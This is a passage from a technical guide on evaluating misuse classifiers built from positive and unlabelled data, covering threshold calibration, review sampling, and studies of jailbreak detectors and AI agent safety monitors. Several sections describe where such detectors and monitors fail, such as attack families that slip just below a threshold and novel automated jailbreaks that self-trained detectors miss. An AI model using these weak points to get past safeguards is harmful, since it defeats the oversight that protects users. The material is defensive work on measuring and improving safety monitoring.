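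Claesen and colleagues tested their bounds on a dataset with 1,000 confirmed positives and 39,000 unlabelled cases, about 49% of which were positive. The bounds closely matched the true curves, even when they allowed for an error of 20% in the share of positives. The precision–recall bounds were wider than the ROC bounds, particularly at low recall, and the researchers warn that the precision–recall bounds are of limited use if the team has only a rough estimate of the share of positives.

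With recall between 67% and 89% and the share of positives, π, between 0.0002 and 0.0029, the precision of the company's classifier could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. If an audit of 100,000 conversations put π between 0.0008 and 0.0012, the range for precision would narrow to between 27% and 53%. Neither range allows for biased selection, as in Kumar and Lambert's example, where severe cases are more likely to be diagnosed.

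Claesen and colleagues give a doubtful example in which the order of two models on AUROC reverses when the assumed share of positives in the pool rises from 0 to 10%. The models' scores go from 72.5% and 73.2% to 75.5% and 74.7%. The formula above would instead give 75.0% and 75.8%, and it can never reverse the order of two models tested on the same traffic. The order on precision–recall area, however, can depend on the assumed share, because precision changes by different amounts at different thresholds.

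### Choosing between models

A company usually trains many versions of a classifier, with different settings or stopping points, and has to pick one. Wang and colleagues recommend two criteria that need only PU data, and used them in their benchmark. The first is proxy accuracy:

proxy accuracy = 2π × recall + share of traffic not flagged

The confirmed cases provide the recall. In the one-sample setting, the traffic must include the confirmed cases as well as the pool. The reason it works takes two steps. True accuracy is π × recall plus the share of traffic that is safe and not flagged. The second part equals all the unflagged traffic minus the missed harm, which is π × (1 − recall). Adding them gives:

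accuracy = 2π × recall + share of traffic not flagged − π

Since π is the same for every classifier, the classifier with the highest expected proxy accuracy also has the highest true accuracy. Mansouri and Ben-David's method uses the same criterion when γ = 2π, except that it counts errors.

The other criterion, proxy AUROC, is the AUROC of confirmed cases against the unlabelled pool. Wang and colleagues prove that it ranks classifiers in the same order as true AUROC, again in expectation. It works in both the one-sample and two-sample settings and doesn't require π.

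These proofs assume SCAR, and they concern averages over many validation samples. A company with 50 held-out positives has only one small sample. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 80% and another 85%, both flag the same share of traffic, and their misses are unrelated. The worse one will catch more of the 50 cases than the better one about one time in five. The chosen classifier's score is also likely to be partly luck, so the company needs separate confirmed cases for the final test. It might train on 100, choose between models on 50 and test on the last 50.

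The table compares the criteria for some of the methods on the benchmark's first CIFAR-10 task. For each method, Wang and colleagues picked the version that did best on proxy accuracy, on proxy AUROC or on accuracy with true labels, then measured it on fully labelled test data. VPU, a 2020 method, does not need the prior, and P³Mix-E is a variant of P³Mix-C. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, chosen by proxy accuracy | Accuracy, chosen by proxy AUROC | Accuracy, chosen by true labels | AUROC, chosen by proxy AUROC | AUROC, chosen by true labels |
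|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative risk, corrected | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| CVIR | 85.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| VPU | 84.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| P³Mix-E | 72.7 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 90.6 |

Proxy accuracy did well on this task. For 22 of the benchmark's 23 methods (counting corrected versions separately), choosing a model by proxy accuracy instead of true labels lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Holistic-PU, the exception, lost nearly 32 points.

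Proxy AUROC was a good guide to AUROC. For 13 of the 23 methods, choosing a model by proxy AUROC led to a higher AUROC than choosing by accuracy with true labels. But it was sometimes a very poor guide to accuracy. The version of P³Mix-E chosen this way ranked images well but classified every image as positive at the default threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a team that uses it to choose a model has to set the threshold separately. Wang and colleagues conclude that the criterion for choosing a model should match the measure the team cares about.

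When harm is rare, a program that never flags anything scores higher than the broad classifier on proxy accuracy, just as it does on accuracy. These balanced tests could not reveal that drawback. The strict classifier would also have a higher proxy accuracy than the broad one unless π were above 0.0017.

The company can fix this by weighting the two kinds of error in the formula according to how bad it considers each one. If a missed harmful conversation is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor of 2 becomes 501. The broad classifier is then the better choice at any prior above 0.000007. Since π is at least 0.0002, the company can choose without a more precise estimate of it.

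Bekker and Davis describe another criterion, which they call the most common one for tuning on PU data:

recall² / share flagged

Under SCAR this equals precision × recall / π, so it ranks classifiers by the product of precision and recall without requiring π. It gives 320 for the broad classifier and 250 for the strict one, compared with 1 for a program that flags everything and 1,000 for a perfect classifier. This makes it much better suited to rare harm than proxy accuracy, but squaring recall also magnifies the sampling error. With 40 of 50 cases caught, the broad classifier's score could be anywhere from about 220 to 400. The criterion also fixes the trade-off between missed harm and false alarms, because the score stays the same if recall halves and the number of flags falls to a quarter. A company that considers missed harm much worse than false alarms should use the weighted formula.

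### Tuning on labels that nobody has

Wang and colleagues object that many PU papers use a validation set with confirmed negatives to choose settings or decide when to stop training. A team with only PU data has no such set, so it may not be able to match the published results. The gap for Holistic-PU shows how much this can matter.

Using full labels only for the final test is different, because they play no part in building the classifier. Saunders and Freitas reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods between 2002 and 2021. In 42 of them, the researchers took a fully labelled dataset, hid some of the positive labels in the training data and kept the test labels. Saunders and Freitas consider this more robust than estimating performance from real PU data, since the test does not depend on SCAR. But the approach assumes that methods that work on such datasets will also work on real PU data,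 where people may have selected the confirmed cases in a way that is harder for the method to handle.

Of those 42 papers, 18 tested three or fewer proportions of hidden positives, including nine that tested only one. The proportion hidden ranged from 15% of the positives to all but one of them. The choice of measures was also poor. Of the 51 papers, 37 reported F1 and 19 reported accuracy, but only seven reported recall and five reported precision. Five papers gave F1 scores for real PU data without mentioning that the scores depended on the SCAR assumption.

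A company can still use the confirmed negatives it has, but those from a random audit add little here. In an audit of 3,000 conversations, the broad classifier would flag only three or four of the safe ones, so the audit would give a much rougher estimate of the false positive rate than the share flagged among a million conversations. Claesen and colleagues likewise found that known negatives improved their estimates only a little.

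### What to report

An honest evaluation of a classifier built from PU data should state:

- How staff found the confirmed cases in the test, and how many there were of each kind.
- How many of them the classifier caught, with an interval, such as "40 of 50, or 67% to 89%".
- What share of fresh traffic it flagged at the same threshold.
- Where the value of π came from, and the precision at both ends of its plausible range.
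- How many flags staff read, if any, and how many were correct.
- The uncorrected figures next to the corrected ones, as Ramola and colleagues and Jain and colleagues recommend.
- How the team chose the model and its settings, and whether it used confirmed negatives to do so.

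## Setting the alarm threshold

The company has to choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Developers usually decide what false positive rate they can tolerate, score a set of benign cases, and set the threshold so that this share of the scores is above it. With a target of 0.1% and 100,000 benign conversations, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed.

The right target depends on what an alarm does. If staff read every flagged conversation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives them 999 safe conversations to read per million, about 33 hours of work. If an alarm blocks a request, false alarms stop users from getting answers to safe requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It expected many false positives and accepted them because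 misuse could be catastrophic. The company later rewrote the policy behind the classifier's training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced blocks, but it would have let through more of the harmful requests.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, rather than setting a fixed target. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, and the rate of missed attacks has a weight of 5. These weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, so in the running example, where safe conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, each missed attack would still count about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

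Even if the benign set contains no harmful conversations, sampling error can push the true false-alarm rate above the target. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that limits the chance of this. With 10,000 benign conversations and a target of 0.1%, the ordinary procedure lets ten score above the threshold. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no more than 0.1%, the company could allow only four. With fewer than 2,995 benign conversations, even a threshold at the highest benign score would not give that assurance.

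### Calibrating on traffic that contains hidden positives

A company with only PU data can calibrate the threshold on curated examples, such as a public collection of harmless instructions, but its users may write quite differently from those examples. It can instead calibrate on its own traffic, but that traffic contains hidden positives.

Suppose the company sets the threshold to flag the top 0.1% of its unlabelled pool, about 1,000 conversations. If all 800 hidden positives rank first, only 200 of the flagged conversations are safe. The real false positive rate is 200 in 999,000, or 0.02%, a fifth of the target.

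The strict threshold doesn't reduce recall in that case, because the classifier has caught all the harm. It does reduce recall when the scores of harmful and safe conversations overlap. If only 400 of the 800 hidden positives are in the top 1,000, the other 600 flagged conversations are safe and the real false positive rate is 0.06%. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 999 safe conversations might raise recall from 50% to 70%. If so, the strict threshold misses 160 harmful conversations that the company could have caught while still meeting its target.

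The gap between the target and the real rate can't be much larger than the share of hidden positives in the pool, so the gap matters most when the target is close to that share or below it. The table assumes that all hidden positives rank first.

| Target rate | Pool conversations flagged | Safe ones among them | Real false positive rate | Recall on hidden positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 9,198 | 0.92% | 100% |
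| 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 0 | 0% | 62.5% |

With a target of 0.05%, even a perfect classifier would miss 300 of the 800 hidden positives.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) that hidden positives make the threshold too strict if the classifier flags a larger share of them than the target rate. If it flagged a smaller share, the threshold would be too loose, but only slightly when harm is rare. In the worst case, all 1,000 flagged items would be safe and the real rate would be 0.1001%.

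However, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that the rate can exceed the target if unrecognised positives also entered the data used to train the scoring model, as they do in PU learning. The company should at least calibrate on traffic that the classifier did not train on, or the threshold will be too low for new traffic.

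Published false positive rates can also include hidden positives. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. The method has since revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the false positives include every conversation that Claude flagged and the stronger classifier did not, some of them may have been real misuse.

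### Correcting the threshold by reading a few cases

Bashari and colleagues compared several ways to clean a contaminated calibration set. The table gives averages over six image datasets at a target rate of 1%. The last column compares the number of outliers (the positives) each method detected with the number detected without correction.

| Treatment of the calibration set | Real rate, 1% hidden outliers | Real rate, 5% hidden outliers | Relative detection, 5% hidden outliers |
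|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the top-scoring cases unread | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Read 50 random cases, keep only the benign ones | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Read the 50 top-scoring cases, remove the outliers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove every outlier (not possible in practice) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring cases without reading them also removes benign cases that happen to score high, which makes the threshold too low. Fifty random cases are too few, because this method needs at least 99 benign cases to flag anything at a target of 1%, and 999 at a target of 0.1%. Reading the 50 highest-scoring cases worked nearly as well as removing every outlier.

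The company could apply this to a fresh random sample of 50,000 conversations, where its target allows 50 alarms. In the example where half of the hidden positives rank in the top 0.1%, staff would find about 20 harmful conversations among the top 50. Removing them would move the threshold down 20 places and raise the real false positive rate from 0.06% to about 0.09%. The threshold would still be slightly too strict, because a few of the 20 newly flagged conversations, which nobody has read, would also be harmful.

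Staff could also estimate the rate by reading a random 100 of the 1,000 flagged conversations. If 40 were harmful, between about 500 and 690 of the 1,000 flags would be safe, so the real rate would be between 0.05% and 0.07%. The company could then lower the threshold, read a random sample of the newly flagged conversations, and repeat until it estimated that 999 flags were safe. A random audit of all traffic would be far less useful because it would include few flagged conversations.

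The correction should be cautious if the company needs to be confident of meeting its target. Yao and colleagues found that adjusting the threshold with an unbiased estimate of the contamination failed to keep the error below its limit with the promised probability. Their method requires an estimate no higher than the true contamination, so the company would use the low end of its interval and assume that 690 flags were safe.

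Heavy contamination can greatly reduce recall. In one of the paper's examples, the scores of the two classes follow overlapping bell curves and 15% of the calibration cases belong to the wrong class. A threshold set for a 5% error rate then has a real error rate of 0.6% and catches 30% of the other class instead of 64%.

### Calibrating on curated prompts

Curated prompts can cause the opposite error. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of attacks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a language model break its safety rules. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the model, and the fifth, which is simpler, looks for improbable text. The curated benign prompts came from Dolly, a collection of instructions, and the real ones from ToxicChat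 and WildChat, collections of prompts that people had sent to chatbots.

Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly. For a detector called MTK, which compares each prompt with benign and malicious reference examples, the false positive rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so its threshold was too low for real traffic. Its benign reference examples included other Dolly prompts, which may partly explain the lower scores.

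When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real prompts, false positive rates came close to 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of its apparent success had come from a threshold that flagged too many benign prompts.

At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. Harm is so rare in the running example that even a 1% rate would produce far too many false alarms, so the company would need a much stricter threshold than any in these tests.

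A small change in the threshold can make the difference between catching a family of attacks and missing most of it. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a real false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The attacks in that family had similar scores, mostly just below the first threshold. If hidden positives made a company's threshold slightly too strict, its detector could miss almost all of such a family, and the average detection rate over all families might barely fall.

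### What new reference examples do to coverage

Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference examples with examples resembling one family of attacks, recalibrated the threshold to 5%, and measured detection again. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious examples. The table gives the average detection rate over three versions of the reference set.

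| Chat model | Target family, before | Target family, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three models, the new examples greatly improved detection of the target family but reduced detection of other families. On Mistral, they reduced detection of both. In the control, detection of the target family did not improve on any model, so the gains came from the kind of example added.

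A PU team could see the same effect whenever it adds newly confirmed cases, mostly of one kind, to its training or reference data. It should therefore recalibrate the threshold after each update and compare how well the classifier detects each kind of harm at the new threshold.

### How far the results carry over

The jailbreak study used small samples. With 200 calibration prompts, a 5% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and chance alone could produce a real false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. Most measured rates were higher than that. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with Dolly, so sample size does not explain the gap. The 1% results are less certain because they depend on about ten calibration scores and 500 benign test prompts, and a detector at the target rate would flag only five of those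 prompts.

The chat models are also old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some of the detectors were adaptations of the original versions, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. WildChat's benign labels came from automatic tools, so some of its "false positives" may be attacks that the tools missed. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the results little, but subtler attacks would remain. Finally, the attackers did not adapt to the detectors, and real attackers might do better.

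*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) also found that thresholds transfer poorly, in tests of a text-similarity safeguard for AI agents. One threshold raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the tasks and document formats changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

A system can also refuse a smaller share of a developer's traffic than of the data used to set its threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one system refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. These figures include any harmful queries that the systems refused, so the real false positive rates may have been lower.

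The false positive rate also varies within a company's traffic. Google's researchers selected a probe that, at a single threshold, wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it. A calibration set with too few security questions would give a low overall rate and hide how often the probe flagged people who work in security.

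For most teams working with positive and unlabelled data, recent traffic is a better calibration set than curated prompts. Its hidden positives shift the threshold in a known direction, and staff can correct the error by reading a few dozen conversations. With curated prompts, a team can't tell how far off the threshold is until it tries the classifier on real traffic.

### Starting from the confirmed positives

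A team can instead choose the share of harm it wants to catch and set the threshold from its confirmed cases. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) puts the threshold at the fifth percentile of 595 harmful scores, so 95% of them lie above it. With only 50 held-out positives, the company would need a wider margin. It could miss at most one of the 50 if it wanted to be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of harm, by the rule Yao and colleagues describe. This method also assumes SCAR. If that assumption fails, the threshold might be much too high for the kinds of harm that staff rarely confirm.

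This method puts no limit on the number of alarms, so it suits a first stage that passes suspicious cases to a better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of one system to flag the vast majority of their red-teaming examples. That stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second, far too much to refuse outright.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

Traffic changes, so any threshold needs occasional recalibration. But if a company automatically reset its threshold every week to flag the top 0.1% of traffic, it would flag 1,000 conversations per million no matter how many were harmful. If harmful conversations rose from 1,000 to 3,000 per million, even a perfect classifier could flag only a third of them.

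It is safer to keep the threshold fixed between recalibrations and watch the share of traffic it flags. If that share doubles, harmful traffic may have increased, or the innocent traffic may have changed. Staff should read a random sample of the new flags to find out which before changing the threshold.

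## Deciding which unlabelled cases people should review

A conversation becomes labelled once someone reads it and records a verdict. If the company keeps both kinds of verdict, every review adds a confirmed harmful or safe case, and with enough of both the company can go back to ordinary supervised training. But it can only pay people to read a tiny fraction of the unlabelled conversations, so it has to choose which ones they review.

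Suppose the classifier from the previous sections scores a million new conversations. It flags 2,000, of which 800 are harmful, and misses 200 other harmful ones. Staff have about 33 hours, enough for 1,000 reviews.

If reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations, they might find 500 harmful ones. This would stop more known misuse and add more confirmed positives than any other plan. But nobody would read the 200 harmful conversations below the threshold, which are the most likely to be of an unfamiliar kind.

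If reviewers read 1,000 conversations at random, each harmful conversation would have the same chance of being picked, whatever the kind of harm. But they would find only one on average, which is too few for a useful estimate of π.

### Splitting a budget of 1,000 reviews

The company can combine the two approaches by dividing the traffic into bands by score and reading a random sample from each.

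| Band | Conversations | Harmful | Read | Harmful ones found, on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 160 | 5 |
| Next highest scores | 38,000 | 150 | 200 | 0.8 | 190 |
| All the rest | 960,000 | 50 | 400 | 0.02 | 2,400 |

The last column is the inverse of a conversation's chance of being read, the same weight as in the earlier correction for propensity. Adding up the weighted finds gives an unbiased estimate of the total:

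5 × 160 + 190 × 0.79 + 2,400 × 0.021 = 800 + 150 + 50 = 1,000

The standard error is about 390, compared with 1,000 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 6,600 reviews to get the standard error down to 390. But staff find about 161 harmful conversations instead of 500.

A single audit will rarely produce an estimate of 1,000. Staff will usually find no harmful conversations in the bottom band and either none or one in the middle band, which gives an estimate of about 800 or 990 respectively. In about one audit in 50, they will find a harmful conversation in the bottom band, which will add 2,400 to the estimate. Even after 400 safe verdicts, the bottom band could still hold up to about 7,200 harmful conversations, at 95% confidence. Ten such audits with no harmful conversations found there would lower that limit to about 720, if the traffic stayed the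 same.

Dobi and colleagues use a smoother version of this at Pinterest. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as one selected by views alone.

Favouring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation where about 0.5% of views went to violating content, selecting items by views and score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. A less accurate risk score widened the interval less, by up to 63%, and left the estimate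 unbiased, because the weights depend only on the selection probabilities, which the company sets.

The same weights can be used in training. Staff chose the reading rates, so the company knows each find's propensity without estimating it. A single case with a weight of 2,400 could still distort a small training set. To limit this, *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) caps each label's weight at four times its value under uniform sampling, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

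### What happens when staff review only high scores

In the earlier example with two languages, staff had confirmed 180 of the 500 harmful conversations in English and 20 of the 500 in other languages. Suppose staff now read the highest-scoring conversations and find another 250 harmful ones, all in English.

Reviewers have then confirmed 430 of the 500 harmful conversations in English, but still only 20 of those in other languages. Once the classifier is retrained on these labels, an English conversation needs only about a 5% chance of being harmful, down from 11%, to outrank every conversation in other languages, so the next round of review will be even more English. If the classifier still catches 95% of the harmful conversations in English and 30% of the rest, the company's measured recall will rise from 88.5% to 92%, while true recall stays at 62.5%.

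Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim. Each claim has two characteristics, both between 0 and 1, and the probability of fraud depends on a weighted sum of them, where both true weights are 1. The insurer always picks a claim where both characteristics equal 1. It learns that the weights add up to 2, but not what each one is, because weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit its data as well as the true ones do. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates had settled on wrong values.

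A second simulated insurer chose claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, and it recovered the true weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works. Their simulation makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because real claims vary more and the top of a real queue does not contain a thousand identical claims. Every simulated claim was also at least 50% likely to be fraudulent.

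If the probabilities were accurate, this rule would give each band a share of the reviews equal to its share of the harm. The company would read about 800 flagged conversations, another 150 from the middle band and 50 from the rest, and would find about 320 harmful ones. That is twice as many as it would find with the split in the table, but it would read far fewer conversations from the bottom band.

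Revelas and colleagues also prove that an insurer that records both outcomes can fit its model as if it had chosen the claims at random, provided that its choice depends only on what it has already observed and the model has the right form. A company that keeps only its verdicts of "harmful" loses this advantage.

Reviewing cases only after an alarm also leaves some periods without labels, so nobody can confirm that those periods were harmless, according to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a study of how to monitor and repair safety classifiers. Labels gathered after an alarm can also be misleading. When the researchers retrained a classifier on 480 of them, its recall rose by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five runs it blocked more harmless material than their standard allowed.

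### Reviewing the cases that confuse the classifier

Active learning chooses the cases expected to improve the classifier most, often the ones it is least sure about. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested four such strategies for training classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each strategy added 500 comments to a starting set of 30. None was reliably better than choosing comments at random.

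A language model had already removed comments that were not about immigration, and roughly a fifth of the rest were hostile. Random selection works well in a pool like that. The company's 2,000 flagged conversations, of which 40% are harmful, are similar, so a random sample of them may be as useful as a more sophisticated selection. The random sample also provides an estimate of precision.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a more promising result from Google's advertising business. A language model labels a large number of ads, and experts then review pairs of similar ads that received different labels. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more when trained on 250 to 450 expert labels than when trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and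 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on one task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one, but a smaller model showed almost no improvement.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the experts' labels were better and the cases they labelled were better chosen. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41. Krause and Chang say that labels need agreement above 0.8 to outperform the crowdsourced data reliably, so a company whose reviewers don't agree should probably fix that first.

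### Finding false alarms from agent monitors

Yan and colleagues studied a review queue where the goal is to find the safe cases. Their monitors read records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools, and raise an alarm if the agent seems to have acted unsafely. In four combinations of monitor and dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false. The monitors' scores did not separate false alarms from genuine ones, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem.

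The positive class here is "safe". For each combination, the researchers had 40 runs known to be safe and between 249 and 949 unlabelled alarms for training. The selection bias is extreme because the monitor accepted all 40 known safe runs, while the safe runs to be found are the ones it rejected. A false alarm had no chance of being among the 40, so its propensity is zero and no weighting can correct for that. A classifier trained in the usual way could learn to imitate the monitor.

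Their method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell the 40 accepted runs from the alarms. Its boundary shows roughly where the monitor starts to object, which is different from where runs become unsafe.
2. Move a copy of each safe run's internal representation to the nearest point on that boundary, to make it more like a false alarm. If the run had to move far, the method relies mostly on the original.
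3. Train a neural network to score the safe runs above the alarms, with a smaller penalty for giving a high score to an alarm that looks as if it might be safe. Otherwise, training would push down the very cases that reviewers want to find.
4. Train three such networks from different random starting points and take each alarm's median rank. Then train a final network partly to reproduce that order, so that the result depends less on the accidents of one training run.
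5. Adjust the order using groups of related runs. An alarm can rise if its group resembles known safe runs, even when few of those are close to the alarm itself. The final adjustment is larger for alarms that the three networks are expected to rank alike.

The method sets the order in which staff review alarms and doesn't cancel any. Of the 510 alarms in the test, 239 were false. The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find near the top of each list. Results for trained methods are averages over three runs. PULDA was the best earlier PU method overall.

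| Order of review | 27 reviews | 52 reviews | 104 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.67 | 37.00 | 65.00 |
| PULDA | 17.00 | 31.00 | 53.33 |
| Small language model as judge | 18.00 | 28.00 | 50.00 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.00 | 24.00 | 50.00 |
| Random order (expected) | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |

The monitor's own score ordered the alarms no better than chance. Of the first 27 alarms the new method chose, 84% were false, but this fell to 54% for the last 52, close to the 47% among all alarms. The method is therefore good at picking out a small group of likely false alarms but poor at ordering the rest. Bekker and colleagues' method for selection bias found 12 false alarms in 27 reviews, no better than chance.

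The comparison may be unfair to earlier PU methods. Several of them need the share of positives in the pool, and Yan and colleagues gave them an estimate of 1.0% to 2.4%, calculated without labels, when the true share was 39.4% to 57.9%. Yan and colleagues also tried estimates up to eight times as high, but all were below 20%. Their own method did well with the same low estimate, which is an advantage when nobody knows the true share. But a team could estimate the share by reading 30 random alarms in an hour, and would find that about half were false.

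A larger test used 4,054 alarms from two monitors, of which 638, or 16%, were false. In the top 5% of each ranking, about 200 alarms, the new method found 94 false alarms, PULDA found 66, and the monitors' own scores found 34. A random order would find about 32. In the top 20%, the new method found 241. The new method therefore kept its advantage in a bigger and less balanced queue, but more than half of its top 200 alarms were genuine, so a team that dismissed them all unread would discard over 100 real warnings.

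Reading likely false alarms first produces confirmed safe cases that look dangerous, which could help to retrain the monitor. It doesn't shorten the queue, since staff still have to read each case before dismissing it. A team whose main concern is to stop harm quickly should start with the cases least likely to be false alarms.

The judge in the table was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It read the safety policy, the task and the record of the run, with no examples of safe runs. Without any training for this task, it found one more false alarm than PULDA in the first 27 reviews, but by 104 reviews it was barely better than chance. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method provides information that a second judgment by a language model does not, but their evidence supports this only for a small, dated model. Asking a current frontier model to read 510 alarms would cost little,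 so a team should try that before building a five-step ranking system.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can label far more cases than people can. In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for people to label 3,800 comments and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label nearly 26,000. Classifiers trained on the larger set did better on a test set labelled by people, but only when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed the group negatively. When they asked for a single overall judgment instead, the share of comments labelled hostile rose from 21.8% to 30.2%.

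The study also shows how hard it is to check the cases that a filter removes. Another model had removed about 252,000 comments as irrelevant. GPT-5.2 reread 500 of them and found no mention of immigration. Even if it was right about all 500, up to about 1,500 of the removed comments could be hostile, compared with the 5,651 hostile comments that GPT-5.2 found in the pool.

When harm is as rare as in the running example, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of a model's detections wrong. With a recall of 90%, such a model would mark 1,899 of the company's fresh million conversations, a measured rate of 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, where r is the model's recall and f is its false positive rate:

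true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This gives 0.1% if the company knows r and f exactly. But if f is really 0.05% and the company believes it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.044%, less than half the true rate. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02% would take about 25,000 conversations confirmed to be safe.

Having people reread everything the model marks is more efficient and would take about 63 hours here. Staff could also check a random sample of the rest for missed harm. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) discusses how to choose which of a model's labels people should check. One scheme picks 90% of the labels in proportion to how likely they are to be wrong and the other 10% uniformly at random, so that people may also find errors nobody predicted.

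Using several models can help. Dobi and colleagues compared model labels with those of a single trained reviewer under two policies. Some individual models missed many more violations than the reviewer, with recall up to 14 percentage points lower. A majority vote of three model judgments came within 1.8 points of the reviewer's F1 score on one policy and 0.6 on the other. A single reviewer is also an imperfect standard, since a majority vote of three people beat the reviewer by about 3 points on each policy.

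### Letting the classifier label its own training data

Self-training uses no reviewer. The classifier labels new traffic, and the company retrains it on those labels as if they were correct. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on human labels for the first month, then retrained it every week on its own labels.

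At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. With self-training, it caught 99.7%, the same share as with weekly human labels. The amount of labelled data at the start made a large difference to the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | First month labelled | First week labelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.5% |
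| Weekly, on its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Weekly, on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Self-training works if attacks change slowly enough for last week's detector to catch most of this week's. The self-trained detector failed on new types of attack, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its data. Piet and colleagues also built a second monitor that removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks whether a language model answers them. That monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so its best use may be to find cases for people to review.

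Two attempts to save computation made the detector worse. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about reduced the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 97.8% at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly below the 98.0% caught with no retraining. Self-training that updated only the last layer of the network lowered the share from 96.4% to 95.6%.

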